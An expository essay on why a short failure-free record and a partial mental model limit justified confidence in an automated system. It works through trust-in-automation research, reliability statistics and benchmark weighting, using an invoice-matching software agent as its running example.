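# Why a Short Record and Partial Understanding Limit Confidence in an Automated System

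## What it means to expect an automated system to stay dependable

Research on trust in automation, a field between psychology and engineering, studies how people decide when to let a machine act for them. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of the field, defines automation broadly as technology that actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. This includes both an autopilot and a program that handles invoices. An operator is a person who uses or supervises such a system and can choose whether to rely on it. Operators seldom understand the whole system. They expect it to keep working because they have watched it work for a while and have some idea of how it works. But they may have watched it for too short a time or on tasks that were too easy, and their idea of how it works may be wrong.

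Suppose a company uses a software agent (a program that carries out a multi-step job without asking for instructions at each step) to match suppliers' invoices with purchase orders and approve the payments. Its operator has checked the results of all 200 tasks so far and has found no failures. Checking takes up much of the time the agent saves, so she has to decide whether to stop checking.

### The argument in steps

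1. To call the agent dependable is to make a claim about its future behaviour: that it will continue to do what its users need, across the conditions it will meet.
2. The operator has only two things to go on. One is a record, the finite set of past behaviour that she has observed or logged. The other is a mental model, her own picture of what the agent does, how it does it and where its limits lie.
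3. The record may not be representative of the future. The conditions in which the agent fails may be missing from it.
4. A good mental model could fill that gap, because someone who knows how the agent works can figure out what it will do with an invoice unlike any so far. But her model may be incomplete or wrong.
5. Her confidence can therefore exceed what her evidence justifies, and it can also fall short.

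A record is representative if it comes from the same version of the system and the same operational profile as the future use that the operator wants to predict. Software reliability engineers use "operational profile" to mean the mix of tasks and conditions that a system meets, with the frequency of each. Either the version or the profile can change without anyone noticing. If the 200 invoices all came in spring from domestic suppliers, they are weak evidence about the foreign-currency invoices and credit notes that pile up in December. If the vendor changes the software underneath the agent, the 200 tasks were done by a system that she no longer uses. Statistics can turn 200 clean tasks into an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for the same kind of work. The record is also only as reliable as her checks, since it would still look clean if she had overlooked a duplicate payment.

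Only a mental model lets an operator predict how a system will behave in cases its record doesn't cover. An operator who can read a short spreadsheet formula doesn't need 200 trials, because she can see that it will mishandle a negative amount before one arrives. Hardly anyone can read a complex automated system like the agent that way. In the doctoral thesis *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020; not the Lee of Lee and See) points out that operators in aviation and shipping go through long mandatory training, which can give them an accurate model of their systems. General users now encounter highly developed automation with little or no training. Lee and See treat incomplete understanding as normal, and hold that trust guides people when automation is too complex for full understanding to be practical.

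A finite record can still support confidence, though a critic might object that the argument rules this out because every record is finite. The argument requires only that a record's value depends on how well it covers the conditions to come and how much else the operator knows, rather than on its length. Engineers have confidence in a new bridge with no traffic record because they understand steel and loads. The operator of the invoice agent, by contrast, has a long record but not much understanding.

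Too little confidence deserves as much attention as too much. An operator may still distrust an agent because of failures in an early version that the vendor has since fixed. Her 200 tasks may also have been harder than the ones to come. The steps above show why nothing in the situation makes her confidence match how dependable the agent is, but they give no reason to think that confidence is usually too high.

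### From faith in people to faith in machines

Psychological research on this expectation began with trust between people. In 1983, the sociologist Bernard Barber described trust as a set of expectations that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles with technical competence, and that they will honour their obligation to put another's interests before their own. Two years later, Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust in close relationships starts with predictability, the consistency of what a partner does. Dependability comes next, when trust attaches to the partner's character rather than to particular acts. The last stage is faith, which lets people "go beyond the available evidence", in their phrase as quoted by Jieun Lee. People need faith because relationships run into situations that have no precedent.

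Bonnie Muir applied both schemes to machines, first in 1987 and in full in 1994. She combined them in a table, with Barber's expectations as the rows and the stages of Rempel and his colleagues as the columns. Each cell described what a person expects at a given level of experience. The relevant row for the invoice agent is technical competence. In that row, the expectation under predictability is that the machine's behaviour is predictable, under dependability that it has a dependable nature, and under faith that it "will continue to be dependable in the future".

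Muir, like Rempel and his colleagues, uses "dependability" to mean a disposition that someone attributes to a partner based on past behaviour. The operator of the invoice agent needs a claim about future behaviour, which Muir classed as faith. In Jieun Lee's summary of the framework, faith is an expectation about how the machine will perform in future situations, beyond the evidence of its behaviour. Muir's scheme therefore included limited experience from the start. However long the operator has watched the agent, the step from "it has been dependable" to "it will stay dependable" is of a different kind from the steps before it.

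Muir expected faith to come last, after experience had established predictability and dependability. In her later experiments with Neville Moray, faith came first, while in Jieun Lee's replications, dependability was the best predictor of trust for most of the interaction. The order is an empirical question, but even the possibility that people feel faith before they have any record of a system's performance casts doubt on the idea that confidence simply accumulates with good results.

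### Performance, process and purpose

In 1992, John D. Lee and Moray renamed the bases of trust in terms that suit machines better. Their paper drew on Muir's questionnaire but appeared before her full account. Lee and See later centered their review on these terms, which are performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the automation does, now and in the past, including how reliably it does it. Process is how the automation operates, specifically whether its algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the operator's goals. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether its present use is one they intended.

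For the invoice agent, the 200 clean tasks are performance information. A description showing that the agent compares every line of an invoice with the order and stops when a price differs would be process information. A statement from the vendor that it designed the agent for domestic invoices in a single currency would be purpose information, and would be valuable in December.

Lee and See also dropped the idea of fixed stages. They regard the three bases as levels of abstraction, and think trust develops from whichever information the operator has. Someone with a new system has no record of its performance but may have a clear description of its purpose, so their trust may begin there. Without assuming that trust follows a natural course of development, this would explain why faith arrives early.

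People also infer one basis of trust from another. An operator can estimate performance from an understanding of the process, and guess at the process from the designer's intent. Lee and See also describe the inference from observed performance to the mechanism inside, which is the one someone looking at a clean record is most likely to make. They present it as one of the ordinary supports of trust. It is the weakest of these inferences because many different mechanisms produce the same behaviour over a limited set of cases.

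Take two versions of the invoice agent. One compares every line with the purchase order, while the other compares only the totals. If none of the 200 invoices contained two errors that cancelled each other out, both versions approved the same payments. The operator who thinks "it got them all right, so it must be checking the lines" has picked one of the mechanisms that fit her record, and another 200 invoices of the same sort would bring her no closer to knowing whether she picked correctly. One invoice with a pair of cancelling errors would settle it. (That is a reason to value a deliberate test above a longer wait, at least where the operator can guess what to test.)

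A mental model that comes entirely from watching the system adds no evidence to the record, yet it feels like a second reason for confidence. The operator believes that the agent will cope with December because it coped with spring and because she "knows how it works", but she inferred the second reason from the first. Lee and See report, from research on trust between people, that trust tends to be stable when it rests on several bases and fragile when it rests on one. If that also holds for trust in machines, an operator who has inferred how the system works from its performance may trust it more firmly than her single source of evidence warrants.

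It would help operators to see directly how the system works, instead of inferring it from results. Lee and See recommend that designers show intermediate results in a form operators can follow, and show how past performance depended on the situation. They also suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes serve better than a complex one, because people can understand it well enough to know when to rely on it. They leave open how often it is worth giving up capability for simplicity.

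### Trust, reliance and the fit between them

Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability, where "agent" covers both people and machines. According to Jieun Lee, nearly all later studies of trust in automation have adopted this definition. Reliance is the behaviour of letting the system act or accepting its output, and it often doesn't match trust. The invoice operator may trust the agent completely and still check each payment because the auditors insist, or she may distrust it and let it run because the quarter ends tomorrow. Workload, self-confidence and the effort of switching a system on also affect reliance, so researchers can't measure people's trust in a machine just by observing that they rely on it.

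Calibration is the match between trust and what the system can do. An operator's trust is well calibrated if they expect about one error per hundred invoices from an agent that makes about that many. Trust that exceeds capability usually leads to overreliance, also called misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Underreliance, or disuse, is the opposite failure. In Shoshana Zuboff's field studies of the 1980s, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

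Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An operator who trusts an agent that is right 99% of the time almost the same as one that is right 70% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust depends on the particular part of the system or the particular time. An operator with high specificity might trust the agent with domestic invoices but not with currency conversion, and trust it less in the week after an update.

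For a long clean record, specificity is probably the measure to worry about. Someone can judge the system's average reliability correctly and still check domestic invoices that don't need checking while approving foreign ones that do. A count of 200 successes encourages these errors because it doesn't show which kinds of task it includes.

### Justified confidence and felt confidence

The literature does not always distinguish how much confidence the operator's evidence justifies from how much confidence she feels. The step-by-step argument concerns justified confidence, while much of the psychology research measures felt confidence, typically by asking people to rate their trust on a scale.

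Trust can be calibrated without being justified. Wischnewski and colleagues (2023) call trust calibrated when the trustworthiness users perceive matches the system's actual trustworthiness. Everett, Claessens and colleagues, in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, likewise separate trustworthiness from trust, and both from trusting behaviour. Calibration depends on the facts about the system, while justification depends on the user's evidence. An operator who decides after three invoices that the agent never fails may happen to be right, in which case her trust is calibrated but unjustified. A more careful colleague might form a reasonable estimate from a long and representative record and still be wrong through bad luck.

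People's confidence in a system also changes for reasons that have no bearing on its dependability. Lee and See describe an online survey of more than 1,400 people in which the credibility of websites depended heavily on details such as a listed street address and photographs of the organisation. They also cite a study in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, and gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted the effect. Lee and See accept that models of trust as a rational weighing of evidence are useful for working out how much trust would be appropriate, but they doubt that such models describe how trust develops, since it depends largely on emotion and rough judgements by category.

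Findings about how much people trust a machine therefore cannot establish how much trust their evidence justifies, or vice versa. An experiment in which people overtrust a machine does not show that their evidence was thin, because they may have had good evidence and ignored it. Similarly, a proof that 200 tasks justify only modest confidence does not show that operators feel more confident than that.

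Whether the invoice operator should stop checking depends on the cost of a wrong payment and of her time, as well as on how much confidence in the system is justified. Lee and See note Moray's suggestion that operators who monitor imperfectly may be sensibly balancing the cost of monitoring against the probability of failure. It can make sense to rely on an agent that sometimes errs, or to check a very dependable one if a single error would ruin the company.

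Her choice also affects what she can learn afterwards. Lee and See describe a feedback loop in which an operator who distrusts a system does not use it, so she never sees the good performance that might change her mind. In the same loop, an operator who trusts the system highly may monitor it less, so her trust keeps growing even if faults occasionally occur. Suppose she stops checking after task 200 and looks at the log again at task 400. The log will show no observed failures in 400 tasks, but nobody will have checked the last 200.

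## What a run without failures can prove

The simplest way to quantify the evidence from the operator's 200 checked tasks is to treat each task as an independent trial, so that the outcome on one invoice doesn't affect the outcome on the next. This method also assumes that the agent and the operational profile stay the same, and that the operator would have noticed every failure. A single unknown number, the agent's failure rate, then describes its behaviour. All of these assumptions are doubtful, but they allow a rough estimate of what 200 tasks without a failure can prove in favourable circumstances.

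### Two hundred independent tasks

The probability that an agent with failure rate p completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. An agent that failed on 5% of tasks would complete 200 in a row only about once in 28,500 attempts, so an operator who sees such a run can dismiss a failure rate that high. But an agent that failed on 1% of tasks would complete 200 in a row 13% of the time, and one that failed on 0.35% would do so half the time.

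By convention, statisticians draw the line at the failure rate that would leave a 5% chance of so clean a run. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. For 200 tasks, the exact value is 1.49% and the approximation gives 1.5%. If the company pays 10,000 invoices a year, her clean record is compatible with about 150 wrong payments a year. The bound shrinks slowly. She would need about 3,000 clean tasks to bring it down to 0.1%, and 30,000 to bring it down to 0.01%.

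In classical statistics, the 95% means that a system with a true failure rate above 1.5% would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). It is easily mistaken for the probability that the true rate is below 1.5%. To get a probability for the failure rate itself, the operator needs Bayesian inference, which starts from a prior, a distribution of belief over the possible failure rates before the test, and updates it on the record to give a posterior.

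The textbook choice is a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Averaged over that prior, the chance of n clean tasks is 1/(n + 1), and the chance of n + m clean tasks is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next m tasks all succeed, given that n already have:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

Under a general form of Laplace's rule of succession, a system that has completed 200 tasks without a failure has a 201/401 chance, or about 50%, of completing the next 200 without one. For the next 1,000 tasks, the chance is 201/1,201, or about 17%.

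These figures depend heavily on the prior, so the table repeats the calculation for two others. The Jeffreys prior, which regulatory guidance suggests according to Zhao and colleagues, puts more weight than the uniform prior on failure rates near 0 and near 100%. The prior in the last row puts half its weight on the possibility that the agent never fails and spreads the other half uniformly over all failure rates.

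| Prior belief about the failure rate | Next 200 tasks all succeed | Next 1,000 tasks all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 50% | 17% |
| Jeffreys | 71% | 41% |
| Half uniform, half "never fails" | 99.8% | 99.6% |

Every row uses the same record. An operator who initially gives the agent a 50% chance of being flawless ends up almost certain that it is, because she thought a clean run had only a 1 in 201 chance if it wasn't. The uniform prior isn't neutral either. It assumes, before any test, only a 1% chance that a commercial product fails on fewer than one task in a hundred. The choice of prior would matter little if the data contained many failures, but with none, it can decide the answer.

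### Failure rates too low to test for

Some systems need far lower failure rates than a company would ask of an invoice agent. Aviation authorities in the United States and Europe want catastrophic failures to have a probability of one in a billion or less per flight hour. By the 3/n bound, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free flight hours, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

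In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli at NASA did a similar calculation for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system fails about once every 10 billion hours on average. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

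They also considered a popular shortcut, the reliability growth model. Engineers test a program until it fails, fix the bug and repeat, then use the trend in failure rates to estimate the rate for the latest version. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the fitted trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The rarest bugs take longest to appear, so using the model still requires most of the testing it was meant to save.

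Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days. They consider this optimistic, partly because someone has to decide whether each answer is correct. The invoice agent may qualify for this exception. If the company has 20,000 old invoices with known correct outcomes, it could run the agent on all of them, and a run without failures would put an upper bound of 0.015% on the failure rate for similar invoices. The exception does not cover flight control software, which receives about ten inputs a second.

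Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to the same conclusion in 1993 and called such requirements "ultra-high". Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, define these as so strict that a system could fall short of them and still pass any affordable amount of testing. The conclusion is about testing alone, so it doesn't rule out that such a system is safe or that other evidence could support the claim. But Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification "relatively modest".

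In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. That is nearly fourteen times the roughly 20 million miles that Waymo had driven when Zhao and colleagues wrote. Kalra and Paddock estimated that showing the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, if deaths occurred at about that lower rate.

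According to Bishop and colleagues, Western aviation authorities ask only for evidence that software developers followed good practice, not for a statistical demonstration that the software is free of dangerous design faults. The British nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent confidence-building measures, including statistical testing. It can ask for more because the systems inside a nuclear plant back each other up, so usually no single system has to meet an ultra-high reliability requirement.

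### When December is not like spring

Everything so far assumes that future tasks will be like past ones. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about systems with machine learning, separate statistical doubt from doubt about the assumptions. The 3/n bound covers only statistical doubt.

Suppose the agent fails on 0.01% of domestic invoices (type A) and 30% of foreign-currency invoices (type B). In spring, 1% of invoices are type B and the rest are type A, so the overall failure rate is 0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 30%, or about 0.3%. At that rate, the agent would complete 200 tasks without a failure about 54% of the time. The operator's record is therefore not unusual, and her upper bound of 1.5% is correct.

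In December, the agent is unchanged, but the share of type B tasks rises to 20%. The failure rate becomes 0.8 × 0.01% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 6%, four times her bound. She should expect around 12 failures in the next 200 tasks, and the chance of another clean run is about one in 240,000. These numbers are invented, and we would need measurements to know how sharply the failures of real systems concentrate in a few kinds of task.

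The operator could have seen the weakness by applying the bound to each type separately. In a typical spring sample, 198 of the 200 tasks are type A and two are type B. The 95% bound is 1.5% for type A but 78% for type B, because two successes rule out only very high failure rates. To get a similar bound for foreign-currency invoices as for domestic ones, she would need about 200 of them without a failure. Only 1% of tasks are foreign-currency invoices, so 200 would take about 20,000 tasks to arrive, and it makes more sense to collect old ones and test the agent on them.

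Researchers on driverless cars have begun to account for this in their statistics. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for estimating the performance of machine-learning components, uses a separate failure probability for each kind of situation instead of one overall rate. This leaves less evidence for each estimate. If the operator splits 200 clean tasks evenly into ten kinds, her bound on the failure rate for each kind is 14%. She can only split the log by kinds she thought to record.

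### Updates, batches and missed errors

A new version of the agent raises a similar problem. Suppose the vendor updates the agent after task 200, and the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the update introduced a fault affecting 5% of tasks. Even 10,000 more clean tasks with the old version would not reduce that 10%. Sixty clean tasks with the new version would reduce it to about 0.5%, because a version with the fault would complete all 60 without a failure only 4.6% of the time.

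The trials may also not be independent. If the 200 invoices arrived in ten batches of 20, each from one supplier in one format, the agent may get each batch entirely right or entirely wrong. The operator then has ten trials rather than 200, and her upper bound is 26%.

Failures may also come in runs without such obvious batches. In 1973 the statistician Jerome Klotz proposed a model with two numbers, the overall failure rate and the probability that the task after a failure also fails. If an agent's overall failure rate is 5% and that probability is 90%, its failures come in runs of ten on average, and it completes 200 tasks without a failure about a third of the time. An agent with the same failure rate and independent failures would do that about once in 28,500 attempts. So a bad month can follow 200 clean tasks even if the agent's average performance hasn't changed.

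The log can also be too coarse or wrong. If the operator's checks catch a random 80% of errors, her bound rises only slightly, from 1.5% to about 1.9%. But her clean record sets no limit on the rate of any kind of error that her checks always miss.

### Taking the least favourable prior

An assessor who uses Bayesian inference has to supply a prior, and few people can honestly state their belief about every possible failure rate. Most could defend something much smaller, such as "I'm 90% sure that this agent fails on no more than one task in a thousand." Conservative Bayesian inference is a method for working from a partial statement like this. Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced it in 2011, and it has four steps:

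1. The assessor states a goal that the developers aimed for, a failure rate ε, and her confidence θ that they achieved it. This should rest on evidence from before the test, such as the design, the verification of its parts or the history of similar systems.
2. She chooses the claim she wants to make, which is that the failure rate is no higher than some less demanding level p.
3. Infinitely many priors fit her statement. The method finds the one that leaves her with the least confidence in the claim after the test. For a run without failures, this prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε, and the rest just above p. A good system is then as bad as she has allowed it to be, and a bad system is as hard to catch as possible.
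4. She updates that prior on the record. After n clean tasks, her confidence in the claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Suppose the goal for the invoice agent is a failure rate of at most 0.1%, and the claim is that the rate is at most 1%. If the operator starts out 90% confident that the agent meets the goal, she needs 83 tasks without a failure to be 95% confident in the claim, and her 200 make her about 98% confident. If she starts out 50% confident, she needs about 325, and her 200 make her only 86% confident. The classical method requires 299 tasks without a failure for 95% confidence, whatever she believed beforehand.

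Zhao and colleagues applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question, using the example of a company that aims to build cars a hundred times safer than human drivers. If an assessor is 90% confident before road testing that the company has succeeded, she needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. If she is only 10% confident beforehand, she needs 476 million. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million falls between the two.

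The 69 million miles add little to the assessor's confidence, though. If she is 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, she is already at least 90% sure that they are as safe, and the test raises that only to 95%. Most of her confidence comes from the evidence behind the 90%, and the method can't check whether that evidence is any good. It only keeps her from adding assumptions without noticing. If she has no evidence that the failure rate is below the goal, ε, the method gives her no confidence that it is, however many miles the cars drive without a failure.

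Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a new version of the car, or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million clean miles, and the assessor wants to make the same claim about the new one. If she is certain that the new version is no worse, she needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, she needs about 19 million more clean miles. If she is 80% sure, she needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed. Discarding the old record and starting again would not reduce this to 69 million, because that figure relied on her being 90% sure beforehand that the old version met the company's goal. For the new version, she has only her 80% belief that it is no worse than the old one.

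Whether a prior is conservative also depends on the question. The prior that minimises an assessor's confidence in a bound is not the one that maximises the number of accidents she should expect, and Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other can make the result too optimistic.

### How clean tests can lower confidence

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that as a system passes more tests without failure, conservative confidence in it can rise to a peak and then fall towards zero. This happens whenever the assessor gives any weight to the possibility that successes and failures cluster, and has no definite belief that the system might be completely free of faults.

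A small example shows why. Say the operator considers three possibilities for the invoice agent:

- It fails on 0.1% of tasks, independently. She gives this a 90% chance.
- It fails on 1% of tasks, independently. She gives this a 5% chance.
- It fails on 1% of tasks overall, but her test invoices are so alike that it either passes all of them or fails all of them. She gives this the remaining 5%.

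The early clean results make a 1% failure rate with independent failures less likely, so her confidence that the agent is the good one rises from 90% to about 93% by task 200. After that, further clean results lower her confidence. The good agent fails once in a thousand tasks, so it should have failed about five times by task 5,000, whereas an agent whose test cases are all alike has a 99% chance of a clean record however long the test runs. Her confidence in the good agent therefore falls to 71% after 2,000 clean tasks and 11% after 5,000.

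Salako and Zhao mention two ordinary reasons successes might cluster like this. The tests may be easier than real work, or the people judging the results may be missing failures. In the extreme case, where the tests either all pass or all fail, a system that fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 uses can have just under a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are.

The fall in confidence depends on which possibilities the operator considers. If she had included an agent that never fails, a long clean record would have favoured that possibility. Salako and Zhao accept including it when a system is simple enough to be perfect. Their companion paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), shows that confidence then levels off instead of collapsing. In the example, if the good agent never fails, her confidence settles at about 95%.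 Salako and Zhao think that a safety system in a nuclear reactor may be simple enough to justify considering this possibility, but that the software of a driverless car is not.

The falling curve is also a worst case, the least confidence that someone's stated beliefs would allow. It means that a longer run of the same tests can't settle whether the tests are any good. It doesn't mean that a system becomes more likely to be bad as its clean record grows, or that a sensible person should trust it less after 5,000 clean tasks than after 200. To judge the tests, the operator needs other evidence, such as a check on whether her test cases match real work, or a few planted errors to see whether she would catch them. In some cases in the companion paper, a record with some isolated failures even supports more confidence than a spotless one, because isolated failures are evidence against the idea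 that tasks all succeed or fail together.

### A log that doesn't say what went wrong

Logs often record that a system failed but not how. The invoice agent can fail by paying an invoice it should have stopped or stopping one it should have paid, and a log might record both as "error". Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, worked out how much this matters for a driverless car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or not intervening when it should.

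Leaving the type of failure out of the log makes no difference until the monitor first fails, because there are no failures to classify. In the paper's example, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then a single mistake. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions to restore 95% confidence. An assessor whose log doesn't record the type, using the same conservative method, would put the figure at about a thousandth of that and still believe the estimate was cautious.

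If the assessor knows less about the types of failure, the gap has no limit. Suppose she has evidence only about the monitor's total failure rate. She can't rule out that a good monitor would miss dangers but never intervene needlessly. If the log shows one needless intervention, such a monitor couldn't have produced it, so her worst-case confidence drops to zero, and no number of correct decisions raises it again. She would have missed this problem if the log had recorded the failure without its type. To avoid the drop to zero, she needs evidence that even a good monitor will occasionally make each type of mistake.

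The thousandfold gap is between two worst cases, and Salako and Muhammad chose the reliability targets for illustration, so it doesn't show how far ordinary assessments go wrong. When a log is coarse, they propose running the calculation for every combination of failure types consistent with the log and accepting the lowest resulting confidence. It would be easier for the invoice operator to record what kind of error she found.

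### Smaller claims, made in stages

A short record without failures is still very good at ruling out systems that fail often. Strigini (2025) gives an example in which 90% of new, properly certified airliner types have at most a one-in-10-million chance of an accident per flight, but 10% turn out much worse, with a one-in-100 chance. A passenger on a brand-new type, knowing nothing else about it, then faces a risk of about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility that the certification was wrong. But an airliner that bad has only about a one-in-23,000 chance of completing 1,000 flights without an accident, so after 1,000 safe flights this possibility adds almost nothing to the risk. A type with a one-in-1,000 chance of an accident per flight would be harder to rule out, since it would survive 1,000 flights more than a third of the time.

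Less demanding claims need much less evidence. Zhao and colleagues considered vehicles restricted to places such as farms and factories, with a target of one failure in 1,000 miles. With 90% prior confidence that the vehicle is ten times better than the target, fewer than 1,000 miles without a failure are enough for 95% confidence that it meets the target. The classical method needs two to three times as many.

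Bishop and colleagues also suggest that a company estimate the probability that nothing will go wrong over a limited period, such as the next year, instead of a failure rate for the system's whole life. Their "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation over which the risk of something going wrong stays acceptable. As the system operates without accidents, the horizon moves further out and the company can run more vehicles, a process they call "bootstrapping" confidence. A growing fleet uses up the horizon faster, so the company has to keep its growth in line with its evidence.

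The number of future tasks an operator can be confident about depends heavily on prior evidence. With a uniform prior, the operator of the invoice agent can be 90% sure of only the next 22 tasks after 200 without a failure. Suppose the company has added a simple, separate program that blocks any payment that doesn't match the purchase order, and engineers have verified it well enough for her to be 90% sure that no wrong payment can get through. After the same 200 tasks, even with the least favourable prior for the remaining 10%, the chance that the next 200 payments are all correct is at least 97%, and for the next 1,000 it is at least 94%. With the uniform prior, those chances were 50% and 17%.

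Evidence for that 90% is much easier to get for a simple program than for a machine-learning system, so Zhao and colleagues put their hopes in simple safety subsystems that can bring a car to a safe stop if the main software goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues are less hopeful about cars on public roads, because dangerous situations there can be hard to detect and engineers can't establish how well a monitor works without testing it together with the car it monitors. In the later paper *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases in which assessments before operation were badly wrong, and argue that estimates of risk should include the chance of such a mistake.

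Staged deployment doesn't remove risk either. If the operator with the uniform prior extends her reliance one horizon at a time, each stage has a 90% chance of going well. Doubling her record takes about seven stages, and the chance that all seven go well is about 48%, close to what the rule of succession gives for the whole stretch at once. The advantage of going in stages is that she can stop after the first failure, before she has relied on the agent for everything. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) accept some uncertainty at launch on a similar condition, that feedback from operation can be relied on to reduce it quickly.

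The invoice operator should therefore not stop checking altogether after task 200. She could check one payment in five, chosen at random. After another 1,000 tasks she would have 200 new checked results, and if all were clean, the 1.5% bound would apply to the agent's work over the whole period, including the payments she never checked. She would miss about four out of five errors, so this only makes sense if the company can tolerate them. She should keep checking every foreign-currency invoice, because she has seen perhaps two so far.

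## Economic models of users who learn a system's reliability by using it

The bounds on the invoice agent's failure rate took the operator's record as given. In practice she shapes that record, because her choice to use, check or avoid the agent each time determines what she finds out next. Since Phillip Nelson's work in 1970, economists have called products "experience goods" if buyers learn their quality by consuming them. Buyers learn the quality of a brand of tinned tuna quickly, because the next tin will be much like the first.

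Learning an AI tool's reliability can be slow because quality varies from task to task within a single product. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) treats the decision to rely on such a tool as an information problem. As motivation, he cites a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. A user needs to know the tool's local reliability, which is how often it succeeds on the kind of task in front of her, but she usually sees only an average.

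### Known points and the gaps between them

Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The correct answer to each task is a number, and it drifts at random from one end of the line to the other, so neighbouring tasks tend to have similar answers. The AI system knows the correct answer at certain points, scattered at random with an average of λ points per unit of length. For any other task, it draws a straight line between the known answers on either side. If those lie at a and b, the expected squared error for a task at x is

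(x − a)(b − x)/(b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of the gap between two known points. It averages X/6 over a gap of length X. Long gaps hurt users both because the errors in them are larger and because more tasks fall in them.

Gans uses a bridge to explain why users meet larger errors than the average gap between known points suggests. The bridge's spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, and the longer ones sag more. An engineer who averages the spans gets 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under her feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If she considers anything over 6 metres unsafe, she would be wrong to cross on the basis of the engineer's average. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered at random, the average gap is 1/λ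 long, but the average task lies in a gap of length 2/λ. The average error that users meet is therefore 1/(3λ), twice what they would expect from the average gap.

A user who can't tell the gaps from the known points has to accept the system's answers on every task or do without it. Gans gives a perfect answer a value of 1 and doing without the system a value of 0. From the value of each answer he subtracts its expected squared error divided by q, the user's tolerance for error, which is high when mistakes are cheap or easy to spot. On average, she gains from the system only if

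q ≥ 1/(3λ)

Someone who judged by the average gap would adopt the system at half that tolerance. Gans expects this in organisations where managers choose a system for its benchmark scores and workers then have to use it on their real tasks.

An AI system with twice as many known points would have half the average error, but its errors would be just as unevenly spread. On the bridge, doubling the pylons gives spans of 1 and 4 metres, and the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Where a builder puts new pylons matters more. If one span is 2 metres and the next is 8, an extra pylon reduces the average span from 5 metres to 3.3 wherever it goes. But the walker's average, which is weighted by distance, falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6 if the pylon goes in the middle of the long span, and only to 6.6 if it goes in the middle of the short one. A developer judged on the plain average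 has no reason to put it in the long span.

### Which tasks a benchmark counts

The factor of two arises only if the benchmark weights tasks differently from users. In Gans's model, the benchmark counts every gap equally, while users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. A benchmark that sampled tasks as users meet them would give the right average. Gans argues that many benchmarks resemble the one in his model. SuperGLUE, an early test of language understanding, gives its component tasks roughly equal weight regardless of how often people need them. Chatbot Arena, where people submit their own prompts and compare the answers, comes closer to sampling real use.

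A benchmark can also be too pessimistic. The model rules this out by assuming that the system makes its largest errors in the longest gaps, which also contain the most tasks. But developers may instead collect most of their data on the tasks that users bring most often. In the earlier example, the invoice agent failed on 0.01% of domestic invoices and 30% of foreign-currency ones. A benchmark that counted the two types equally would report a failure rate of 15%, fifty times the rate the operator would see in spring.

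Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, states that an organisation gets worse results than the benchmark indicates when it uses a system most for the tasks the system handles worst. He recommends that providers report performance by task category, so that organisations can reweight the scores to match their own mix of tasks.

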